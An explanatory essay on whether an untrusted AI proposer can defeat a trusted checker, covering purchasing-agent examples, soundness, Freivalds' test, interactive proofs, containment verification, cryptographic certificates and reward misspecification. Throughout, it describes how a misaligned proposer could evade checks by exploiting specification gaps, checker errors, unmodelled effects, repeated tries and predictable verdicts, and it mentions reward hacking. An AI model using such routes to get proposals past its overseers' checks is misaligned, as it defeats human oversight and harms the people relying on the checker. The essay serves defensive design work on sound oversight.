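# Can an untrusted AI shape its proposals to defeat a trusted checker?

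## How propose-then-check systems work and where they can fail

In a propose-then-check system, a proposer suggests an action, proof, computer program or plan, and a checker accepts or rejects it before it takes effect. The checker follows fixed rules, and the specification is the written or formal statement of what a proposal must satisfy to be accepted. This design appeals in AI safety because checking often takes far less skill than proposing, so a small checker that people understand could let them use a very capable AI without having to trust it. Proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe to run, is one example, and computer-checked mathematics is another.

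A misaligned proposer pursues aims its users do not share. It might study the checker's rules and write proposals that satisfy them but still cause harm.

### A purchasing agent and its checker

A company might let an AI agent buy its office supplies. The agent is the proposer and each order is a proposal. The checker is a short rule-based program. It reads an order form with four fields (supplier, item, quantity, total price) and approves the order if the supplier is on the company's list, the item counts as office supplies and the total is at most $100. Those three conditions are the specification.

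Designs for large companies are similar. In one scenario in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a purchase order for 1,500,000 exceeds a limit of 1,000,000, and the software suspends the order until the finance director approves it. All such designs assume that the proposer cannot also do the checking. *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026), from the payments trade publication PYMNTS, warns about a single agent that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments, which would leave its proposals without a separate check.

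### Three routes to an accepted harm

Let *A* be the set of orders the agent could write that the program would accept, and let *H* be the set of those that would harm the company. The system fails when the agent proposes an order in both sets, *A* ∩ *H*. The program blocks harmful orders outside *A*, and rejecting a harmless order is only an inconvenience to the company. Safety therefore depends on whether the overlap is empty and, if it isn't, whether the agent can find an order in it.

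An order can get into the overlap through a specification gap. Suppose the agent pays a listed supplier $95 for one ballpoint pen. A pen is office supplies and $95 is less than $100, so the order truly satisfies the specification, which has no rule against overpaying. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) describes a milder case, in which a company approves a renewal with a named supplier and the agent takes a cheaper quote from a different seller. The purchase stays within the card's spending limit, although nobody authorised it.

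In a checker error, the order breaks a rule and the program accepts it anyway, even though the specification is correct. Suppose the program strips letters out of the price field, so that "1.5k" becomes 1.5. An order for $1,500 worth of chairs then passes a $100 limit. Much more careful checkers have had such faults. While using AI agents to build checkers for the answers of automated solvers, Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found defects in three existing proof checkers that could make them accept false claims.

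The last route is an unmodelled effect, a consequence outside what the checker examines or represents. The agent orders $40 USB hubs from a listed supplier, and the hubs contain tampered firmware that opens the company's network to an intruder. The order form has no field for firmware, so an order for tampered hubs can match an order for clean ones in all four fields. The program must then approve both or reject both, because it checks only the form. The company could stop the $95 pen by adding a rule about unit prices, but no rule over those four fields can stop the tampered hubs without also stopping the clean ones.

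In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) measured how much a checker misses when it can't see the facts that decide a case. In one test, a user asks an AI assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file in the folder, named "Team Reference Sheet", is a planning document restricted to HR and management, but nothing the assistant can read reveals that. Across 60 such risky cases, five AI models each took the forbidden action in 54 to 59. A checker that scanned only the content of each action judged 68.8% of the runs correctly, while one that also had the organisation's records about its people and documents reached 93.0%. Nobody in these tests was trying to cheat, so the results don't show how much more a checker would miss if a proposer went looking for such cases.

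These kinds of failure can overlap. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe a purchasing agent with the same $100 limit per order and a $250 limit per day. The agent places three orders of $90. Each passes, but the day's total is $270. If the company never wrote the daily limit into its specification, this is a gap. If it did, but the program keeps no record of earlier orders, accepting the third order is a checker error that occurs because the program doesn't represent the running total. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that the violations organisations care about, such as data leaks, are properties of sequences of actions. Timing can cause a similar failure. In an insurance example from Kurady and colleagues, a program compares a customer's past losses of $210,000 with a limit of $250,000 and lets the case through.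 Another document then adds $75,000, but no later step repeats the comparison.

Moon and Varshney (2026) reach nearly the same division through formal proof in *Containment Verification*. They verify the layer of software through which an AI agent acts on the outside world, and they list three sources of failure. A specification gap occurs when the written policy doesn't capture what its writers intended. An unmodelled effect is a real effect that bypasses the interface described in the proof. The third source is a failed proof that the software enforces the policy, which the verification tool refuses to pass. Checker error can therefore come only from the components that users must take on trust, such as the verification tool itself and the compiler. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a verdict to be reliable. For the purchasing program, it includes the code, whoever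 maintains the supplier list, and the system that is supposed to send out only the order the program approved.

### Soundness and completeness

A checker is sound if it never accepts a proposal that violates its specification, and complete if it accepts every proposal that satisfies the specification. Neither property is enough on its own. A purchasing program could be sound by rejecting every order, including legitimate ones, or complete by approving every order, including those that break the rules.

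Designers who cannot have both soundness and completeness usually give up some completeness. The Philipp project does so openly. Its checkers read certificates, pieces of evidence attached to a claim so that a simple program can confirm it without redoing the work. Rejecting a correct certificate loses a usable result but does not let a false claim through.

Neither definition mentions harm. Soundness removes from the overlap every order that passes despite breaking a rule, but the $95 pen remains because it breaks no rule. Philipp's system locks each specification after review so that the AI agents cannot quietly weaken it, but he concedes that the lock protects a wrong specification just as well as a right one.

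*Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same limitation. In this work, untrusted AI models draft schedules for batteries and power plants, and a trusted program checks every step against hard limits. The researchers trained an attacker to propose schedules that obeyed the limits but cost as much as possible, and it raised costs without breaking any limit. They had anticipated this and included a separate guard that caps the excess cost. The check of hard limits alone would have let the expensive schedules through.

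### Error and search

If one in a million of the orders the program accepts is harmful, an agent that errs at random and places 1,000 orders a year has about a 0.1% chance of placing a harmful one that year. Most companies would accept that risk. But an agent that searches can draft orders privately, discard the harmless ones, and submit one that passes and does damage. Drafting at random, it would need about a million drafts on average. An agent that can read the rules needs far fewer, and the pen takes hardly any search. How hard a proposer searches is called selection pressure, and one measure of it is the number of candidates the proposer considers before submitting one. The company can't see that number because it receives only the submitted order, which looks fine.

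The one-in-a-million figure therefore depends on both the checker and the source of the orders, because a different source will send different kinds of orders at different frequencies. A long clean record with a proposer that only makes accidental errors is weak evidence of how the checker will perform against one that searches for the checker's mistakes.

Purchasing by people and by AI models offers examples of both. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 AI models run online shops for a simulated year in which roughly a quarter of the suppliers turned fraudulent. The model that earned the most, GPT-5.6 Sol, turned ¥100,000 into ¥1,431,425 but ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. It had every reason to avoid fraudulent suppliers, so its failures to do so were errors. The split purchases described in the *Review of Potential Misuse of Purchase Cards*, by the inspector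 general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, were also at least partly errors. Staff split purchases partly because they did not clearly understand what a split purchase was, and approving officials let the same routine orders for restroom supplies through year after year.

When a proposer searches for what will pass a check, its proposals can cluster just inside the limit. In Colombia, public buyers may use quicker and less competitive procedures for purchases below certain values, and these limits move every January with the minimum wage. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, found 49,631 more purchases just under the lower limit than a smooth distribution would predict. The excess moved when the limit moved and did not appear in procedures without a value cap. Careless mistakes would not produce that pattern. Under the higher limit, above which the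 law requires an open tender, 46.2% of the bunched purchases later exceeded the limit, because Colombian law lets buyers enlarge a contract by up to half after awarding it. As in the insurance example, the check came before the value was final. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, had earlier found contract values clustering just below thresholds introduced by a reform.

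A single record rarely shows whether someone evaded a rule deliberately or broke it by mistake. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* describes auditors who matched US government card transactions and found about 226,000 potential split purchases, worth more than $560 million in total. Each part was under the $10,000 threshold, where scrutiny is lighter. Some of those buyers may have been dodging the threshold and others may have misread the rule, but their individual orders would look identical.

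### The arithmetic of repeated tries

A rejected proposer can usually try again. One speaker in a talk from the technology publisher IT Revolution recommends discarding any plan that nobody can prove safe and having the agent generate another until one passes. This advice is sound if the checker is perfect, but each new attempt is another chance for an unsafe plan to get past an imperfect checker.

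Let the checker miss a bad proposal with probability *m*, and let the proposer submit *n* bad proposals whose outcomes are independent. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ.

A checker that catches 99% of bad proposals has *m* = 0.01. The chance that it catches all of 300 bad proposals is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 95%. That chance reaches 50% at the 69th try. Raising the catch rate to 99.9% lowers the chance over 300 tries to 26%, and getting it under 5% requires a catch rate of about 99.98%.

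Independence is a strong assumption, though, and when it fails, the agent's chance of success can be lower or higher than the assumption implies. The purchasing program is deterministic, so it gives the same order the same verdict however often the agent submits it. Suppose "99%" means that the program always catches 99 of every 100 kinds of bad order and never catches the hundredth. An agent that picks one kind at random and submits 300 copies then has a 1% chance of success. If it instead tries 300 kinds chosen at random, its chance is again about 95%. An agent that can tell from the rules which kind passes succeeds on the first attempt. Human checkers come closer to independence in one respect, because a tired reviewer may approve on Friday an order they refused on Monday.

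One remedy is to limit the number of tries. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) gives each level of checking in its agent design a finite number of rejections, after which the system stops and reports which level failed. If a checker catches 99% of bad proposals, five independent tries give a 4.9% chance that at least one gets through. But the limit only counts proposals that reach the checker, so a proposer that can predict verdicts can discard the proposals that would fail before submitting one. Afoud and Wu also warn that a deterministic check will pass any proposal whose errors its rule does not cover.

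The other remedy is to make the check sound, which means bringing *m* to zero, so that repetition gains nothing. Zhou and colleagues tested this against an adversary that knew the whole system and replanned at every step to cause as many violations as it could. It broke a limit in every run when it acted directly, but in none when its actions had to pass the exact check. The checked system was slower because the trusted solver had to do all the work itself. They also show that the check must be exact, because an estimate with an error of up to ε may pass an action that misses the safety threshold by less than ε.

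### What kind of claim this is, and what evidence bears on it

The misaligned proposer is an assumption researchers make for analysis, not a finding about present AI models. Philipp does not assume targeted malice but requires the design to hold against an agent that behaves like an adversary. Moon and Varshney go further and assume the AI may take any action the interface allows. These assumptions are useful because a guarantee that covers every possible proposal does not depend on anyone's judgement of the proposer's motives. Researchers have also run experiments that set an untrusted model against its overseers. According to Moon and Varshney's summary, the defences lowered the rate of successful attacks, but not to zero.

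Mathematical results are the only evidence that can cover every proposer at once, including ones nobody has built. They hold only as far as their assumptions do, and these are usually about the specification and the trusted base. Proof assistants, the programs that check formal proofs line by line, provide a practical test of those assumptions because they now receive large numbers of AI-written proofs, and each false one they accept is a checker error that others can reproduce. Audits of specifications can show how often experts write down something other than what they meant, although an audit of honest mistakes probably understates what a determined search would find.

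Experiments with human reviewers and trained models as checkers give estimates of *m*, but only for the proposals tested. Tests of AI agents under automatic scoring and written rules show whether current systems exploit gaps when they gain by it. The best-known form is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. Reward hacking is evidence of search whether or not the agent wishes to do harm. In contracts, tax and regulation, well-paid people have spent decades looking for arrangements that pass the rules, which provides evidence no laboratory has. However, they work far more slowly than software, and they face courts that can ask what a transaction was for.

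## What a checker can guarantee against any proposer

Checking an answer often takes far less work than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error, while confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a few seconds. Computer scientists describe this difference with two classes of yes-or-no questions. A computer can quickly answer questions in P. For questions in NP, it can quickly confirm a "yes" if given the right evidence, such as the two factors. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that checking is easier than finding for some problems.

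John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects that we can learn little from this about problems in general. A problem belongs to NP only if its answers are easy to check, so the comparison leaves out all the problems where checking is hard.

### Programs that halt

Wentworth's counterexample is a request for a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Writing one is easy, since a single instruction that prints "hello" will do, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can decide, for every program, whether it halts. If such a method existed, someone could write a program that applies the method to its own code, then loops forever if the method predicts a halt and stops if it predicts a loop. The method would be wrong about that program.

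Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that a person who wants a program that halts doesn't have to determine whether every program halts. Suppose the proposer offers a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and halts if it finds one. The checker can reject it without determining whether the axioms are consistent, and ask for a program that obviously halts.

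Christiano's checker gives up completeness to get soundness, and a simple rule for checking that programs halt shows how this works. A checker could accept only programs made of basic instructions that always finish, with no loops, backward jumps or function calls. Each instruction then runs at most once, so every accepted program halts, regardless of who wrote it or why. But the rule also rejects some programs that halt, such as one that counts to ten in a loop. The designer could extend the rule to allow loops with a fixed number of repetitions, and each such extension would let in more halting programs. Turing's result means, however, that no sound checker that always reaches a verdict from the program alone can accept every program that halts.

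A proposer can show that a program halts by giving the number of steps it takes, because the checker can run the program for that many steps and confirm that it stops. But no form of checkable evidence covers every program that runs forever. If one did, an algorithm could decide whether any program halts by running it while searching through every possible piece of evidence that it never stops. Eventually either the program would stop or the search would find valid evidence, but no algorithm can decide halting for every program.

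That matters because safety claims are usually claims that something never happens. If a program leaves the company's backups alone and we add a final instruction that deletes them, the new program never deletes the backups exactly when the original never halts. So a sound checker for "never deletes the backups" must reject some harmless programs, even when the proposer supplies the best possible evidence. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a general limit of this type for tools that check programs in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*. They also formalize the belief that finding sound statements about a program is harder than checking them.

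Wentworth thought that asking the proposer to try again was not enough, because a hostile proposer would look for programs that fool the person as well as the checker. Christiano expected that someone could then point out the trick. Wentworth answered that people rarely notice the tricks that work on them, so seeing few is weak evidence that few exist. Christiano replied that people can look for such cases, and that when somebody points out the tricks in a contest for deceptively written programs, laypeople recognise them fairly quickly.

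The two were arguing mainly about cases where a person decides what counts as obvious, and only experiments can show how often people get that wrong. When the checker instead applies a fixed rule that somebody has proved sound, the proof already covers hostile proposers.

### A certificate with two steps

Certificates make a strict rule less costly, because the proposer does the work of making its claim easy to confirm. Philipp illustrates this with a tiny logical formula. Its variables *x* and *y* can each be true or false, and it has four clauses:

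1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

The claim is that the formula is unsatisfiable, which means no choice of values makes all four clauses true. In security work, an "unsatisfiable" verdict can mean that no attack path exists. Someone who claims that a formula has a solution can provide it for others to check, but someone who claims there is none has no such example to offer. Here a checker could try all four combinations of values, but a formula with 300 variables would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

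Each of the certificate's two steps consists of a new clause and a hint that lists the earlier clauses it follows from. Step 5 adds the clause "*x*" with the hint 1, 2. The checker assumes that *x* is false. Clause 1 then forces *y* to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so *x* has to be true. Step 6 adds the empty clause, which no values can make true, with the hint 5, 3, 4. Clause 5 makes *x* true, and clause 3 then forces *y* to be true, which makes clause 4 false, so no values satisfy the formula.

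The checker follows the hints and never searches, so its program can be small enough for people to prove correct. The proof relies on the fact that each accepted step adds a clause that must be true whenever the earlier clauses are. Suppose a proposer drops clause 4 and claims that the other three are unsatisfiable. The claim is false, because setting both variables to true satisfies all three. Those values would also satisfy every clause that a valid step could add, but they can't satisfy the empty clause. No certificate for the false claim exists, so even a cleverer proposer can't find one.

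A proposer can still fail to prove a true claim. If step 5 listed clauses 1 and 3 instead, the checker would assume that *x* is false, derive *y*, find clause 3 already true and reach no contradiction. It would reject the certificate even though the formula is unsatisfiable. For some families of formulas, the shortest certificate made of such steps also grows exponentially with the size of the formula, so a proposer may have the right answer but no practical way to prove it.

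### Freivalds' random test

A checker can sometimes avoid much work by accepting a tiny chance of error. Suppose a proposer submits a matrix *C* as the product of two matrices, *A* and *B*, each a square table of numbers with 1,000 rows and columns. Recomputing the product the standard way takes about a billion multiplications.

Rūsiņš Freivalds published a faster test in 1977. The checker draws a random list *t* of zeros and ones, the same length as a row of the matrix. It computes *Bt*, then *A*(*Bt*), and compares the result with *Ct*. That takes three multiplications of a matrix by a list, or about three million operations. If *C* is correct, the two results always agree.

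For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the proposer submits *C* with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). If the checker draws *t* = (1, 1), then *A*(*Bt*) is (41, 93) and *Ct* is (41, 94), so it rejects *C*. If it draws (1, 0), both results are (19, 43), so it accepts the wrong product. The checker catches the error with two of the four possible lists.

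One half is the worst case for any wrong product, of any size. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which applies the test to a product from a language model, contains a short argument for this. Let *D* = *AB* − *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has a non-zero entry somewhere, say in row *j* and column *k*. Fix every number in *t* except the *k*th. Changing that number from 0 to 1 changes the *j*th entry of *Dt* by exactly the non-zero entry, so at most one of the two choices can make it zero. A wrong product therefore passes a round with a probability of at most ½. With fresh random numbers each time, it passes 20 rounds with a probability of at most

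(½)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

which is just under one in a million. Twenty rounds take about 60 million operations, still only a seventeenth or so of the work of multiplying the matrices again.

The purchasing program described earlier had no such bound, and an agent that could predict its verdicts needed only one try. In Freivalds' test, the chance of error comes from the checker's own random numbers, so the proposer's skill doesn't affect it. If a proposer submits 300 different wrong products and the checker draws fresh numbers for each, the probability that it accepts at least one is at most about 0.03%.

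The bound holds only if the proposer has fixed its product before the checker draws the numbers. A proposer that knew the list would be (1, 1) could submit (44, 49) as the second row. Both entries are wrong, but they add up to 93, so the check passes. With 1,000 columns, a proposer that knew all 20 lists could be certain of passing every round nearly as easily, because the errors in a row would have to satisfy only 20 equations and it would have 1,000 numbers to adjust.

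*Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which develops audits of computations by language models, therefore limits the bound to "a fixed incorrect product". A proposer can fix its answer by publishing a cryptographic commitment, which it can't alter later. But an auditor who has only the commitment can't run the test on a company's secret model weights. The company must also reveal the weights or supply another kind of proof about them.

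Each round is less likely to accept a wrong product if the checker draws its random numbers from a larger set than 0 and 1. In a finite field, where arithmetic wraps around at a fixed size, the probability of error in one round falls to one divided by the number of elements in the field, according to *Maverick* (2026). The method in Thaler's *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (2023) needs only one random number *r*, from which the checker builds the list 1, *r*, *r*², and so on. Multiplying a row by this list evaluates a polynomial at *r*. Two different polynomials of degree at most *n* − 1 agree at no more than *n* − 1 points, so a wrong product passes with a probability of at most (*n* − 1)/*p* in arithmetic modulo a prime *p*.

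*Maverick* points out that when the task is to multiply a matrix by a single list, Freivalds' test takes about as much work as the multiplication itself. The checker might as well do the multiplication without the proposer.

### Interactive proofs

Freivalds' checker asks the proposer nothing after receiving the product. In an interactive proof, the checker (called the verifier) asks questions that depend on random choices, and the proposer (called the prover) has to answer them.

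A familiar example uses two balls and a colour-blind checker. The proposer claims that the balls have different colours. The checker holds them behind its back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether it swapped them. A proposer that sees two colours always answers correctly. If the balls are the same colour, it can only guess, and its chance of being right 20 times in a row is again one in 1,048,576. After 20 correct answers, the checker can therefore be confident that the colours differ, even though it can't see the difference. If the proposer could see the coin, it would pass every time, even with balls of the same colour.

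For the general case, let *f* be the function to compute, *x* the input and *y* the proposer's claimed answer. Thaler gives this soundness condition: for every input *x*, every strategy the proposer might follow and every false answer *y* ≠ *f*(*x*),

Pr[the checker accepts] ≤ δ.

The probability comes only from the checker's random choices. The proposer's strategy may use unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the rules. Completeness requires that a proposer with the true answer can convince the checker with high probability. By convention, the checker may accept a false claim or reject a true one with probability up to 1/3, because repeating the check can reduce both errors. If true claims always pass, the checker can require a claim to pass 13 separate runs, and a false claim then has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being accepted.

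The extra power of these proofs depends on random questions. Without them, the proposer could work out every question in advance and send the whole conversation as an ordinary certificate. With both randomness and interaction, a fast checker can confirm answers to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, though possibly in an enormous amount of time. One example is deciding who wins certain two-player board games under perfect play. Researchers believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, so a limited checker can, in principle, verify a much more capable proposer's answers to very hard questions.

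Many practical systems guarantee soundness only against proposers with limited computing power. Thaler calls such a protocol an argument rather than a proof. In an argument, convincing evidence for a false claim can exist, but finding it would take an impractical amount of computation, for example because the proposer would have to break a cipher. This protection is less certain when the proposer might be much better at mathematics than the people who chose the cipher.

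Designers also often avoid the conversation by replacing the checker's coin flips with the output of a hash function, which scrambles its input in a fixed way. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) shows that this replacement can make a sound protocol unsound. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that the attack will lead to breaks in practice and explains that it extends a known weakness to situations that are still highly contrived. His assessment is reassuring about known attacks, but it isn't a guarantee against every proposer.

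### Programs that carry proofs

In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula described proof-carrying code, which applies certificates to software from strangers. The consumer, who will run the program, publishes a safety policy. A trusted tool reads the program and produces a logical formula that is true only if the program obeys the policy. The program's author must supply a proof of the formula, and a small checker on the consumer's side confirms the proof before the program runs.

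Suppose the policy allows a program to read only memory cells 0 to 99. The program tests whether a number *i* lies in that range and then reads cell *i*. The trusted tool produces a formula that is roughly "if *i* lies between 0 and 99, then cell *i* is one of the allowed cells", which is easy to prove. If an attacker deletes the test, the formula becomes "cell *i* is always one of the allowed cells". That formula is false, and the old proof doesn't fit it. If an attacker changes the program and it is still accepted, the changed program also obeys the policy.

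The policy in this example covers memory and nothing else. A payroll program could satisfy it and pay everyone the wrong amount.

### Containment verification

Moon and Varshney prove properties of an agent's framework, the software that turns the AI model's output into actions such as opening a file. They prove nothing about the model itself. They work in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool, and represent the AI as a procedure that returns an action but has no code inside. The proof can use only the fact that the action comes from a fixed list, so it must hold for every choice the AI could make.

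They applied the method to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, with four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside its workspace folder, use only approved tools and take no more than a set number of steps. If the agent asks for a file outside the folder, the framework refuses and sends nothing out.

The soundness theorem compares two descriptions of the framework: a simple model that states how it should behave, and a detailed one that follows the actual software. At each step, the AI chooses an action *a*, the framework moves from state *s* to state *s*′, and it produces an event *e*, such as a file read or a refusal. The policy is a yes-or-no condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) on that step. The theorem has two premises:

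- In the simple model, every step satisfies the policy, whatever sequence of actions the AI chooses.
- The two descriptions start in matching states, and each step of the detailed one has a matching step in the simple one for the same action. If the simple step satisfies the policy, so does the detailed step.

It follows that every step of the detailed description satisfies the policy, for any AI. The second premise implies that every run of the detailed description has a run of the simple model that matches it step by step, with the same actions. The first premise implies that every step of the simple model's run is safe, so the matching steps of the detailed run are safe too. This holds for every sequence of actions, including any that a more capable AI might choose.

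Moon and Varshney need a further assumption, which they call effect exclusivity, to extend their theorem from the description to the real world. Everything the agent can do to the outside world must pass through the checked menu, and the events in the proof must represent it. The theorem doesn't cover anything the agent does by reaching the network directly or exploiting a bug in the operating system. Moon and Varshney mention a Linux flaw that let programs gain extra privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade. They recommend putting the framework inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage if something gets around the menu.

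If one of the menu's entries is "run any command", the proof can guarantee only that the agent runs commands through that entry. The policy can refer only to actions and states, not to whether the agent tells the truth. If the agent can email customers, for example, the policy can restrict the addresses but can't stop the agent from lying.

Moon and Varshney had AI models write both the specification and the proof. This created a risk of empty specifications, because a model that has read the framework's code might write a specification that only restates the code. The proof would then succeed without ruling anything out. Their barrier prevents this by hiding the code from the model that writes the safety property. That model sees only the menu and a template of what the property should cover. A later step gets the code but can't weaken the property.

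Three automatic tests then check that the specification is valid Dafny, that the proof fails when the system replaces its main content with something trivial, and that the proof fails when a model inserts a plausible mistake.

Moon and Varshney tried two agent workflows, each with and without the barrier, and all four runs passed every test. But in one run without the barrier, the safety condition was true only because it had nothing to apply to, just as "every file on this list is harmless" is true of an empty list. The template had no field for that workflow's important actions, and the model, which could read the code, left the nearest field empty. With the barrier, the model used that field to stand for the missing one, so the condition applied to something. Moon and Varshney conclude that passing the tests is necessary but not sufficient, and they propose another test that would catch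 empty conditions. None of their models was trying to cheat, and a model that was would have good reason to look for more of these omissions.

### Certified speculative execution

A checker can refuse a bad file request with little harm, because the agent just doesn't read the file. But power grid operators must run some set of plants every hour, even when the proposer has offered only bad schedules. Zhou and colleagues therefore give the checker a trusted solver to fall back on. The AI drafts several steps at once, covering four hours at a time in most of the battery tests. The checker simulates the draft, stops at the first step that breaks a limit, and keeps the longest safe opening part that also passes a separate cost test. If no part of the draft passes, the solver supplies one action, which the checker also examines before it takes effect.

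Under their safety proposition, every step the system carries out obeys the hard limits, whatever the source of the drafts. The proof has only two cases, because a step can take effect only if it comes from the AI or the solver, and in both cases the checker must admit it.

The proposition explicitly assumes that in every state the system can reach, the solver can find an action that the checker will admit. If demand ever exceeded what all the plants could produce together, no such action would exist and the guarantee would fail. The checker's simulation must also predict the next state correctly. Zhou and colleagues added random errors to those predictions in the battery tests and found no violations, because the checker used the solver more often. But random errors are a mild test, since a hostile proposer would look for states in which the simulation is wrong.

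The argument does not depend on how good the AI is. One language model with 12 billion parameters broke a limit in 98% of runs when it controlled the battery directly. With the checker in place, it broke no limits, and costs were about 3% higher than with the solver alone.

The guarantee about cost is weaker. It also assumes that the system's estimates of future cost are off by no more than a known amount ε, and the permitted excess grows with ε each time the checker accepts part of a draft. In the power-plant problem, an attacker free to maximise cost used up the whole nominal allowance.

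### Cryptographic certificates for actions

In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes that an AI agent attach a short cryptographic proof to each important action, showing that the action complies with a written policy. The receiver could check the proof without trusting the agent, repeating its work or seeing its private data. Gabbay describes this as a cryptographic version of Necula's idea. The scheme does not restrict how the agent is built.

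The method turns the policy into arithmetic, with zero for true and any positive number for false. "*a* equals *b*" becomes (*a* − *b*)². "And" becomes addition, because a sum of numbers that are never negative is zero only if all of them are. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if any factor is. A purchasing rule might require that the supplier number *s* is 3 or 7 and that the total *T* equals the unit price *u* times the quantity *q*. It becomes

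(*s* − 3)² × (*s* − 7)² + (*T* − *uq*)² = 0.

An order from supplier 7 for ten items at $4 each, with a total of $40, gives zero. The same order from supplier 5 gives 16, and the receiver should reject it.

A valid certificate establishes that some private data exist that, together with the action and the public data, satisfy the translated policy, subject to a small chance of error and the assumptions of the cryptographic system. Gabbay is explicit that it doesn't establish that the policy was wise, that the translation was free of bugs or that the cryptographic settings were properly chosen. Because the certificate shows only that suitable private data exist, the agent may be able to invent them. If the policy requires an approval code and any eight-digit number satisfies the equations, the agent can make one up. The policy has to tie the private data to something the agent can't forge,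 such as a manager's digital signature.

The scheme is still a proposal. Gabbay sets out the mathematics and a plan, and work on a practical implementation continues.

### What each guarantee is relative to

| Method | What holds | What it depends on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate of unsatisfiability | Whoever wrote the certificate, an accepted formula has no solution | A correct checker that reads the right formula | Whether the formula describes the real problem |
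| Freivalds' test, 20 rounds | Any wrong product passes with a probability of at most 1 in 1,048,576 | A product fixed before the checker draws its random numbers | Whether these were the right matrices to multiply |
| Interactive proof | Any false answer passes with a probability of at most δ | Random choices the proposer can't foresee | Whether the question was the right one |
| Proof-carrying code | Any accepted program obeys the safety policy | The tool that produces the formula, and the proof checker | Harm the policy doesn't mention |
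| Containment verification | Every modelled effect obeys the policy, whatever the AI chooses | Effect exclusivity, the Dafny tools and the software that connects the AI to the framework | Effects outside the menu, and lies in permitted messages |
| Certified speculative execution | Every step obeys the hard limits, whoever drafted it | An exact check, an accurate simulation and a solver that always has an allowed action | Harm within the limits, such as high costs |
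| Cryptographic certificate of validity | Some private data satisfy the translated policy, unless the proposer can break the cryptography | The cryptographic assumptions and settings, and a correct translation | Whether the policy is right and the private data are genuine |

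## Why a proposal can obey every rule and still do harm

Even a sound checker accepts the harmful proposals that its specification fails to rule out. Real specifications always leave something out, because nobody can write down everything they care about. Economists studied how much harm such omissions cause for decades before AI researchers did.

### Twelve units and three goods

A town has 12 units of money to divide among roads, schools and clean water. The value of each is the square root of the units it receives, so 1 unit gives a value of 1, 4 units give 2 and 9 units give 3. The best split is 4 units each, for a total value of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.

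Now the town hires an agent and rewards it only for roads and schools. The agent follows its instructions exactly and spends 6, 6, 0, which is worth √6 + √6 + 0, or about 4.9.

If the town started with most of its money in water, the reward would seem to work at first:

| Roads | Schools | Water | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 5.91 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 5.89 |
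| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 5.69 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 |

Most of the loss comes at the very end, when the agent takes water's last unit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove general results of this kind. In their model, a person values *L* attributes of the world, but the agent's reward depends on only *J* of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. They show that if the agent's optimisation settles, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the agent could lower a missing attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one and score higher, so its optimisation would not have settled.

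Their main theorem says when the outcome becomes worse than any level one cares to name. It has two conditions:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns or rising costs usually have this effect.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough for its loss to outweigh everything else.

The town can lose at most 4.9 because spending on water can't fall below zero. If the first condition fails, the omission may cause no loss. For example, if every unit were worth 1 wherever the town spent it, spending 6, 6, 0 and spending 4, 4, 4 would both be worth 12.

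Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also model a content recommendation service. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Whichever two of these the designers reward, the total of all four eventually drops below its starting level.

One remedy is to make the agent leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. Then, if the reward values the mentioned attributes as the person does, any gain in reward is a real gain. The person can also keep changing which attributes the agent may trade. Starting from 2, 2, 8, the town could first let the agent trade roads against water while schools stay fixed. That leads to 5, 2, 5, worth 5.89. Trading schools against water then gives 5, 3.5, 3.5, worth 5.98, and further rounds bring the split as close to 4, 4, 4 as the town likes. A checker could try to enforce "nothing else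 changes", but it would have to monitor attributes that its designers did not think to list.

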